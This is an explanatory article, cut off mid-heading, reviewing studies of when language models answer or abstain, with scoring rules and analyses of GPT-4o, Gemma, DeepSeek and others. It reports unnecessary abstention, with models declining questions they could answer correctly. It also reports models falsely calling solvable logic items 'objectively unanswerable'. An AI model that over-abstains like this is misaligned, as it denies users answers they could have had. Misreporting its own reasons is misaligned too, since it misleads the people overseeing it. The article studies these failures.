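# Why language models answer or abstain wrongly even when they hold the knowledge

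## The answer-or-abstain task and its four failures

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution it computes over possible next tokens. Given a factual question, it can nearly always produce text in the form of an answer, even when its training data did not contain the fact. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. One remedy is to let the model reply "I don't know" when it is unsure, and many recent experiments test how well models use that option.

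Most of these experiments use an answer-or-abstain protocol. Fixed instructions require the model to give either one answer or a set abstention phrase, and a program scores the response. Abstention here means declining because of doubt or missing information, which is separate from refusing a harmful request.

A model can have the relevant fact, or a usable sign that it lacks the fact, and still return the wrong output, so a low score under such a protocol does not always indicate ignorance. Saying that a model "has" or "knows" a fact means that some procedure can draw the right answer, or a warning of error, out of the model. Researchers disagree about which procedures should count.

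### From question to score

Several steps lie between the question and the score. The model retrieves the fact from its parameters or reasons its way to it. It forms some signal of how certain the result is, compares that signal with a threshold, and writes either a final answer or the abstention phrase. A parser then extracts the answer and a grader marks it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use a two-stage version of this account, in which the model forms a confidence signal and then applies a threshold to it. They offer it as an account of what the model computes and make no claim about how the network carries it out. A network may well perform several of these steps at once, but experimenters can look for a loss at each step, and they have found losses throughout the process.

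The first failure can occur at retrieval. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) scored candidate answers from three models' internal states and, separately, from their observable outputs. The internal scores revealed more knowledge in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures, found that some correct answers ranked first but never appeared, even after extensive sampling.

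The certainty signal can lose information too. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's certainty from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and by asking it to rate its certainty in a separate pass. They found a richer signal than either measurement captured when they decoded the model's internal activations just before the answer.

Even a good signal helps only if the model applies the right threshold to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists the conditions for following a stated threshold. The model must have the option to abstain. It must compare the threshold with its chance of being right, not with some other quantity. Its estimate of that chance must be good enough to act on, and must determine whether it answers or abstains. Naming the abstention phrase in the prompt meets only the first condition, though this alone can make a model abstain more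 often.

Then the model has to write the answer down. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to reply with one word, YES or NO, to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote neither word in 113 of 1,200 free-form replies and was 84.8% accurate overall. Accuracy was about 94% when Villuri and colleagues instead took the answer from how much the model's output scores favored YES over NO, using one fitted cut-off.

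The parser and the grader can misread a sound reply. Exact-match grading rejects a valid answer whenever the reference list omits its wording. Because of this risk, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) adds a partial human audit to its automatic grades. Abstentions are even harder to grade. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes partial abstention, in which a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. For one model in Moon's experiments, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

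### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points (lambda, the penalty) and abstaining earns 0. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p(1 + λ) exceeds λ, that is, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold, τ (tau). It is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so ordinary accuracy grading rewards guessing. Nobody can observe p for a single question, so *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's stated confidence instead and checks whether the model answers when that confidence is above τ and abstains when it is below.

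Papers write this rule on different scales. Terven and colleagues give 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Dividing the original points by 1 + λ produces those numbers, because 1/(1 + λ) = 1 − τ and λ/(1 + λ) = τ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in effect add τ to each of these, so that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention τ and a wrong answer 0. With λ = 3, a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention therefore earn 1, −3 and 0 on the original scale, 0.25, −0.75 and 0 on the second, and 1, 0 and 0.75 on the third. Dividing every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, cannot change which action does better. (One trap for readers who compare papers: the 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prints a penalty of 2 beside the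 threshold of 0.75, where its own formula gives 3.)

A small example shows how much the threshold affects the score. A model faces ten questions, and its true chances of answering them correctly are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so answering a question with chance p of being correct scores 4p − 3 points on average. The average is 0.6 for each of the first two questions, 0.2 for the third and −0.2 for the fourth, and it falls to −2.6 for the last.

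Two measures help compare policies on these questions. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defined both for neural networks.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Expected score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only above 0.75 | 30% | 13% | 1.4 |
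| Answer only above 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Answer everything | 100% | 46% | −8.4 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The knowledge is the same in every row. Terven and colleagues relate the columns through an identity in which the average score per question, on their scale, equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). A policy therefore scores better than always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. When accuracy is below the threshold, wider coverage increases the loss in proportion. A model gives up 0.2 points by wrongly skipping the third question but loses 2.6 by wrongly answering the last one.

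### Good rankings, bad actions

To follow the rule, a model needs confidence estimates that are good in two respects, calibration and ranking. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai's group borrows the statistician A. P. Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

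A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If its confidence on the same ten questions is 0.8 + 0.2p instead of p, the values run from 0.98 down to 0.82. Their order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too, but every value is above 0.75. A model that follows the rule will therefore answer every question, and its expected score is −8.4. If the model instead reports 54% on every question, it is calibrated, because it gets 5.4 of the ten right on average. But that confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, and at this penalty the model would abstain on all ten.

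Because ranking and threshold can fail independently, Geifman and El-Yaniv treat them as separate problems. Their method takes any confidence score that can rank answers, then uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target.

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They showed it 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from the premises. The model replied YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its margin, the output score for YES minus the score for NO, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The margins were about 4.6 standard deviations to the YES side of the cut-off, so the model said YES even to the conclusions it ranked lowest. Fitting a single correction to the cut-off raised accuracy to 81% on logical structures left out of the fitting. Four worked examples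 in the prompt did about as well (81.9%), mainly by moving the margins back to the cut-off. This was a very small model on an artificial task with no option to abstain, but the same arithmetic applies to the choice between answering and abstaining. A cut-off displaced this far would make a model always answer or always abstain.

### Three tests of whether a model knows

As Moon points out, a negative score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or makes bad decisions about when to answer. The most direct way to tell is a forced-answer test, which asks the same question with no option to abstain. Under a threshold of 0.75, Moon's 12 model versions all scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, but when forced to answer, they answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly.

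Forced answers overstate a model's knowledge when it guesses correctly and understate it when it fails to produce an answer it holds. By this test, the model that always replied YES had no knowledge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* describes a gentler version, which supplies only the first token of the correct answer and leaves the model to produce the rest. As a control, the experimenters also supply wrong first tokens, matched for answer type and prior probability, to separate recall from completion of a hint. Changing the prompt can also change the answer, so a model that answers correctly when forced might have answered wrongly under the original instructions if it had not abstained.

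Confidence is the second kind of evidence. Experimenters take it from output probabilities or from the model's own statement. In a common variant, P(True), they show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84 for detecting failures this way across eight settings, which is useful but well short of reliable. It is hard to tell which measure of confidence reflects what the model acts on. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues concede that their method has a related weakness, because a decision that contradicts the model's stated confidence may still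 agree with an internal estimate that the stated number doesn't convey.

The third test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations. For the model that always replied YES, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training. A probe can recover information about the truth that is missing from the model's output. When the model must pick YES or NO, its final hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer, so each step can lose some of that information but cannot add any.

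However, a probe may pick up information that the model never uses or that is not knowledge of the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes predicted a model's failures with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72. A baseline with no access to the model's internals, the average failure of five other models on the same question, reached 0.86 to 0.93. The probes mostly picked up how hard the question is for models in general. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, add that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and much less whether the output is true, so a falsehood built on a strong learned association looks much like a fact. When models wrote free answers, Villuri and colleagues could match or beat probes with ten surface features of the answer text.

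So a probe by itself is weak evidence that a model knew the answer to a particular question. If the model is forced to answer several times and is correct at a rate well above guessing, that is much stronger evidence, because it shows that ordinary questioning can elicit the knowledge.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

How far above the guessing rate is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at the rest, succeeding at rate g. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

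k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

An accuracy of 70% on four-option questions, where g = 0.25, implies that the model knows 60% of the answers. On true-or-false questions, where g = 0.5, the same accuracy implies 40%. For open questions with short answers, g is usually close to zero, so the correction changes little.

Examiners used the same correction on people long before language models existed. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices per question. If the examinee answers every question, dividing that score by the number of questions gives k. The formula assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses blindly, an assumption Lord (1974) called "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*.

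Partial knowledge can make the formula overestimate what a model knows. A sample question from Kumaran and colleagues asks who received an engineering award in 2010, and the four options are three personal names and "Golden Gate". Any competent reader can rule out the last, so the real guessing rate is at least one in three. At that rate, 70% accuracy implies that the model knows 55% of the answers, not the 60% implied by a one-in-four rate. False beliefs have the opposite effect. A model that favors one plausible wrong option does worse than chance on the questions it doesn't know, so the formula underestimates what it knows.

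Frary also mentions a finding that when human examinees go back and answer questions they had left blank, they do better than chance.

### Four ways to go wrong

Unnecessary abstention is abstaining on a question the model can answer correctly. For example, a model may reply "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Mongolia with the option to abstain, but answer Ulaanbaatar every time when asked without it. One correct forced answer is not enough to identify this failure, because the threshold depends on how often the model is right. In the ten-question example, the ideal policy declines seven questions, and a single forced attempt at each would produce 2.8 correct answers on average. Counting these as unnecessary abstentions would be a mistake, because the ideal policy makes none.

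Confident hallucination is a wrong answer stated without reservation when the model should have abstained. For example, a model asked for the birth date of an obscure village schoolteacher replies "14 March 1871", although its probabilities were spread thinly over hundreds of dates. Whether the model should abstain also depends on the penalty, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving at λ = 1 but not at λ = 3. An answer with a 90% chance of being right will still be wrong one time in ten, but that is bad luck rather than a failure of the decision to answer.

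In a wrong finalisation, the model has some or all of what it needs to answer correctly but submits a wrong final answer. For example, a model asked how many days lie between 3 March and 17 April might count 28 days to the end of March, add 17 to get 45, and then submit 28.

A well-formed but wrong output is a reply that the scoring program accepts as valid although its content is wrong or does not match the model's conclusion. For example, if the instructions number four options from 0 to 3, a model may correctly choose the second option but reply "2", which denotes the third. The parser raises no error because it finds a valid number in the expected place. This reply is also a wrong finalisation, since the model had reached the right answer, so audits that assign each failure to a type or cause need a rule for such overlaps.

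### Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody can

An abstention may be correct because this model does not know, or because the question has no available answer. Wen and colleagues keep the two apart in their formal definition. They give the question a score for whether anyone could answer it and the model's response a score for confidence, each with its own threshold, and the system should abstain if either score falls short. (They add a third score, for agreement with human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests.)

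The schoolteacher's birthday may belong to either group. Another model, or the same model with a search tool, could find it if a parish register records it, but no improvement in the model will help if no record survives. Kalai and colleagues expect that even very accurate models will face some questions like this, and give unlisted birthdays as an example. Other questions can't be answered as worded because they leave out a quantity the answer depends on or assume something false.

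When a question has an answer, a forced-answer test can show that the model knew it. When a question has no answer, every definite answer is wrong, so p is zero and any penalty above zero makes abstaining the better choice. The model can then know only a fact about the question, such as that it never gives the train's speed. Evidence that the model noticed this must come from something other than a forced answer, such as a line in its written reasoning that points out the missing speed before the model gives an arrival time anyway.

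## GPT-4o declines questions it had answered correctly

Kumaran and colleagues demonstrate unnecessary abstention with a simple experiment. They asked a model the same 1,000 questions several times, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Comparing the rounds shows which questions the model declined after having answered them correctly.

The experimenters mainly tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer systems have since overtaken. It is still a good test case because the experiment isolates the decision to answer. GPT-4o had to reply with a single digit and no written reasoning, so it could not lose the answer partway through an argument or word it badly. The probabilities it assigned to the digits also gave the experimenters a direct measure of its confidence.

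The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of about 4,000 hard factual questions. For each one, a smaller model wrote three wrong options: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. In Phase 1, GPT-4o chose among the four options. In Phase 2, it could also reply "5" to abstain. Phase 3 altered confidence inside the network, which requires access to a model's activations, so it used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, instead of GPT-4o. In Phase 4, the prompt stated a confidence threshold. Gemma, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B also went through Phases 1, 2 and 4.

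### The price of abstaining

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it was forced to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%, though every question had a correct option. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only about five percentage points above its forced score.

When GPT-4o had the option to abstain, its correct answers per 1,000 questions fell from 637 to 300 and its errors fell from 363 to 134. It lost 337 correct answers and avoided 229 errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, this raises the score only when the penalty for an error is more than 337/229, or about 1.47 points. At a penalty of 1 point, GPT-4o would have scored 274 by answering everything, but it scored 166 with the option to abstain.

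If the penalty for an error is more than 300/134, or about 2.24 points, the answers GPT-4o gave have a total score below zero, and it would do better to abstain every time. Its policy therefore beats both always answering and always abstaining only for penalties between 1.47 and 2.24.

GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. It declined 566 and kept 300 correct answers, compared with about 276 if it had declined the same number at random. When it had to answer, it was right on about 60% (337 of 566) of the questions it later declined. These figures are net, because its preferred option changed between the two phases on 18% of questions, but changes in both directions largely cancel if they are random.

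The other models made similar trades, on very different scales. All figures are per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct when forced | Correct / wrong / abstained with the option | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 637 | 300 / 134 / 566 | 337 | 229 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 677 | 138 / 42 / 820 | 539 | 281 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 80B | 658 | 401 / 161 / 438 | 257 | 181 | 1.42 |
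| Gemma 3 27B | 551 | 416 / 312 / 272 | 135 | 137 | 0.99 |

DeepSeek is the extreme case. It declined 82% of the questions, and its forced accuracy on those was about 66%, almost the same as its accuracy on the whole set. Gemma abstained far less and roughly broke even at a penalty of 1. (The paper gives Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered as 60.5%, but the shares in the table make it 57.1%.)

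### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of GPT-4o's 337 lost answers were only lucky guesses to begin with. With four options, the correction for guessing turns its forced score into

k = (0.637 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.516.

On this estimate, GPT-4o knew 516 answers and guessed at the other 484. The same assumption gives a rough count of unnecessary abstentions. Blind guesses produce three errors for every correct answer, so when GPT-4o avoided 229 errors by abstaining, it also gave up about 76 correct guesses. The other 261 correct answers it gave up were ones it knew, so about 46% of all its abstentions were unnecessary.

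This is probably too high, because GPT-4o did not guess blindly. When it was wrong, it chose the similar option most often and the unrelated one least often, which suggests it could often rule out a wrong option. If it could always exclude one wrong option, the estimate of what it knew falls to 46%, and the number of known answers it declined falls to about 222. If it could always exclude two, the figures are 27% and 108. Even on that assumption, about one abstention in five was unnecessary.

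The formula ignores partial knowledge, so no single guessing rate can show whether GPT-4o abstained because it lacked the answers. Repeated forced answers are better evidence, and Kumaran and colleagues collected them, originally to measure how difficult each question was. They ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times, with the options in different orders, and recorded its success rate. If GPT-4o abstained mainly because it lacked the answer, this rate should predict its abstentions well. It barely predicted them, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.019 (0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and 1 is perfect).

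### A soft threshold

Confidence predicted abstention better, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106. The experimenters measured confidence as the probability GPT-4o assigned to the option it chose in Phase 1, when it could not abstain. Raw probabilities from these models are far too high, so the experimenters applied temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. They chose the constant that best calibrated the confidence on 1,000 separate questions.

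They then fitted a logistic curve to the Phase 2 decisions. Leaving aside the adjustment for difficulty, it has the form

chance of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − C)/s)),

where C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, and s sets how gradual the change is. A very small s would give a strict rule, under which the model always abstains below T and always answers above it.

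Kumaran and colleagues did not give the models a confidence threshold for answering. For GPT-4o, they report an implicit threshold T of about 77% and an s of about 20 percentage points, which makes the boundary very soft. Under the formula, GPT-4o would still abstain 27% of the time at 97% confidence and still answer 27% of the time at 57%. The implicit threshold was 74.2% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and only 38.6% for Gemma, with boundaries about as soft.

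The 77% threshold is doubtful. In the model with confidence alone, the coefficients imply that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The 77% comes from a fit with further predictors, but these improved the prediction too little to justify moving the threshold by 20 percentage points. GPT-4o would look more cautious with a threshold of 77%, which would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points per error, than with one of 56%, which would suit a penalty of about 1.3.

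Still, in a statistical model with all the predictors, confidence had a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, of how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or of any feature of the question's wording.

Stated confidence, which the models gave on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", predicted GPT-4o's abstentions almost as well as the calibrated probabilities did. With the same control variables, the pseudo-R² was 0.148 for stated confidence, 0.153 for the probabilities and 0.215 for both together. But on the test questions, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.746 for the probabilities and only 0.546 for stated confidence. (The main text gives 0.90 for the probabilities, from the calibration step.)

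This helps explain why GPT-4o chose so badly which questions to decline. Its output probabilities contained a usable signal of which answers were right, but its decisions followed that signal only loosely and also tracked another signal that barely predicted correctness.

### Turning confidence up and down

A correlation between confidence and abstention does not show that one causes the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering in Phase 3, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activations as it runs and measuring how the output changes.

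They built the pattern from questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each question, they computed a margin, Gemma's confidence in the best option minus its confidence in abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with high margins and for 25 with low margins, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

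On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained on about 28% with no steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Moving from the low-confidence push to the high-confidence one lowered accuracy on the questions it answered only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 1,000 questions, correct answers rose from about 198 to 499 and errors from about 137 to 431, so Gemma was right on about half of the extra questions it answered. The steering changed Gemma's activations but gave it no new information.

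It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The margin includes the probability of the abstention option, so the high and low groups differ both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it came to abstaining. The pattern may partly encode a leaning toward the digit 5.

The mediation analysis has the same weakness. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and the experimenters used two. One was the shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real options. The other was the shift in policy, meaning the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. For each, they multiplied steering's effect on the variable by the variable's effect on abstention. They attributed 67.1% of the total effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the shift in policy. The direct effect was about 39%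 of the total. These shares add up to more than 100% because effects on a yes-or-no outcome are not simply additive.

Gemma always output the digit with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real option. The first intermediate variable measures how far steering moved the gap between the abstention option and the real options, so it would account for much of the effect of almost any intervention that changed how often Gemma abstained. The 67.1% therefore does not show that steering worked through an earlier estimate of whether the answer was right.

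A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids part of this problem. Models answered a question first and decided later whether to show that answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran derived the steering pattern by contrasting activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, recorded just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran also removed the part of the pattern that overlapped with confidence taken from output probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 31B toward low confidence with the remaining pattern still made it abstain more. The probability of an abstention option cannot explain that result, because no such option had been offered when the activations were recorded.

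### Telling the model where to draw the line

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to privately estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right. The model was then supposed to answer if this estimate was above a stated threshold and reply "5" if it was below. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Adding its Phase 1 confidence to a statistical model of abstention that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. The threshold and the confidence mattered about equally.

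But GPT-4o did not follow the rule closely. Based on the fitted coefficients, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, in percentage points. At 80% confidence, a model that followed the rule would answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The corresponding thresholds were about 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma. Even at 100% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 82%. The comparison assumes that calibrated confidence is a fair proxy for the private judgment the prompt asked for, which nobody can check directly.

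Raising the stated threshold by ten points improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 points. A stricter instruction mostly bought more abstention. (Models have shown still less response when the prompt states a penalty and leaves them to work out the threshold.)

With the prompt wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about 34% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, thirteen of the paraphrases made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers kept the one that made it abstain on every question.

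They selected the prompt because it made Gemma obey the threshold, so the threshold's strong effect under that prompt is expected. Adding confidence, which they did not select for, raised Gemma's pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368. Gemma can follow a stated threshold, but paraphrasing the prompt may stop it from doing so.

### Whether the models use their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models use internal confidence to decide whether to answer. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that confidence has some influence on the decision. How much influence it has depends heavily on the prompt, and it leaves much of the abstention unexplained.

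The Phase 2 prompt, unlike the forced-answer prompt, encouraged abstention. It told the model that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The first statement was false for this test, and a model that believed it would have good reason to decline a question whose best option looked only fairly likely. The prompt also set a high standard for answering by telling the model to abstain without a "clearly correct answer". Some of GPT-4o's 566 abstentions may therefore have resulted from the misleading prompt. GPT-4o could have answered those 566 questions correctly, but its abstentions are weak evidence that it would decline as many under neutral instructions.

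Kumaran tested this by removing the cautionary wording in the follow-up, which included GPT-4o. Models abstained less overall but still abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so the warning did not create the link between abstention and error. With the warning, this gap in abstention rates ranged from 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points across two sets of questions and four models that did not write out their reasoning. The Phase 2 totals imply that GPT-4o declined roughly 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right.

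Kumaran and colleagues gave the same cautionary prompt to a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis. It abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the exclusion is understandable, as there was little to fit a curve to. But their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model covers only models that abstained often enough to test. We can't determine from this experiment whether Llama applied a very low threshold to its confidence or didn't use its confidence at all.

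Among the models that did abstain, measured confidence did not fully explain abstention. In Gemma, the activations just before the Phase 1 answer still predicted Phase 2 abstention well after the experimenters controlled for calibrated and stated confidence (AUROC 0.77). The experimenters could not identify the extra information in these activations. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe for correctness at the same point reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what the probe added to the two confidence measures did not predict abstention (0.51).

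In the follow-up, Kumaran suggests that the extra information might be the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Stated confidence predicted the later decision to abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Confidence from output probabilities showed no such gap. In the models without written reasoning, the part of stated confidence that output probabilities did not explain still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

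The gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness also appeared in newer models that reason before answering, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. If this interpretation is right, not being ready to commit to an answer can lead a model to decline a question it would get right, even when its output probabilities strongly favor that answer.

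## Adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions

GPT-4o lost many correct answers when it could abstain, but its cautionary prompt may be partly responsible. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the option by giving three lightweight commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) the same questions with and without "Unknown" among the permitted answers. They added no cautionary wording.

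The true-or-false questions came from two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each item lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model must judge the conclusion from the facts alone. A program generated the FLD items, which read like nonsense ("Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness"), so general knowledge doesn't help. People wrote the FOLIO items, which use ordinary English and need shorter chains of reasoning. The experimenters took 500 items from each dataset, half true and half false, and had the models write out their reasoning before answering.

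All these items had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong. The models still chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The rate of "Unknown" answers was 15% to 22% on FOLIO and 39% to 69% on FLD, depending on the model. Per 1,000 items, the option removed about 198 correct answers and prevented about 147 errors, so it raises the total score only when the penalty for an error is more than 1.35 times the credit for a correct answer. GPT-4o's break-even penalty was similar.

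On four-option questions, the same addition hardly mattered. Ling's group added "Unknown" as a fifth option to questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the items in any dataset. Ling and colleagues conclude that a good deal of abstention is a reaction to the prompt, which they call abstention inflation. (They ran the models on a partner company's servers, and warn that performance there differs greatly from that of the public versions.)

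### What the third option means

How often models chose the third option depended little on the word "Unknown" itself. Replacing it with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even when the replacement was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", which have no relevant meaning, models chose the option almost as often, with an average change of 2.5 points and a maximum of 6.2. Labelling the answers A, B and C or moving "Unknown" to first or second place also had little effect.

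From this, Ling and colleagues infer that the trigger is structural, namely the mere presence of an extra option. The control is weaker than it looks because it changed only the label. On FLD, the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and then listed True, False and Triangular as the possible outputs. A reader who follows that instruction will work out that "Triangular" stands for "undetermined". The test therefore rules out a special attraction to the word "Unknown", but not an attraction to its meaning.

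That instruction also complicates the comparison with four-option questions, because adding an option made the logic items harder but not the four-option ones. The experimenters gave the four-option questions a fifth choice and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, whereas for the logic items they also changed the task. If the only answers are "True" and "False", a model that finds no proof of a conclusion may reasonably answer "False". Once "Unknown" is allowed, it must find a disproof before answering "False", because "Unknown" now covers conclusions it can neither prove nor disprove.

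The models' explanations fit this reading. After each "Unknown", the experimenters asked the model whether the item had been too difficult or was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "objectively unanswerable" 94.6% to 100% of the time, and they were wrong every time. Ling and colleagues take this as a gap between what the models can do and what they report. But a model that has searched for a proof, found none and concluded that none exists would give the same explanation. In that case "Unknown" is a mistaken answer to a logic problem, given with little doubt, and a scoring program cannot distinguish it from an abstention caused by doubt.

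### How many of the declined items the models knew

To find out whether the models could have answered, the experimenters returned to each declined item and removed the option. The models were then right 66.1% of the time. With two choices, though, the correction for guessing gives

k = (0.661 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.32,

so the models knew about a third of the declined items if they guessed at the rest. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and call the result a strict lower bound.

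It is not a strict one. The rerun kept the earlier conversation in view, told the model to pay more attention, and assured it that the item "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This was a second attempt with coaching, and some of the correct answers may have come from the extra work. The guessing rate may also be above one half. If most of the declined items were false ones, a model that says "False" whenever it finds no proof would do well without knowing anything. (Mistaken proofs would have the opposite effect.)

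The first round provides a check, because the models answered the same items then without coaching. If the option did not change accuracy on the items they still answered, the 19.8 points of lost accuracy all came from the 34.5% they declined. They would therefore have been right on about 57% of the declined items in the first round, which implies that they knew about 15% of them.

| Evidence on declined items | Correct | Known, if the rest were guesses |
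|---|---|---|
| First round, no option (estimate) | 57% | 15% |
| Coached rerun, all models | 66.1% | 32% |
| Coached rerun, lowest result (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) | 52.5% | 5% |
| Coached rerun, highest result for one model and dataset | 83.4% | 67% |

The lowest result came from GPT-5.4-nano, which declined 69.4% of the FLD items, about a third of all the abstentions in the experiment. Even with coaching, it did no better on them than a coin toss. Without the "Unknown" option, it had answered 61.9% of the FLD items correctly. On two choices, that accuracy implies that it knew only 24% of the answers and guessed at 76%, so by that measure it declined slightly too few. Ling and colleagues instead present this result as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more items than it had answered correctly.

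DeepSeek, the other example, scored 78.4% on FLD without the "Unknown" option, which implies that it guessed on about 43% of the items. With the option, it declined 42.4%. The similar percentages don't show that it declined the same items it would have guessed on. In the rerun it beat chance by a clear margin, so some of its abstentions were unnecessary.

### Did the models reach the answer and then drop it?

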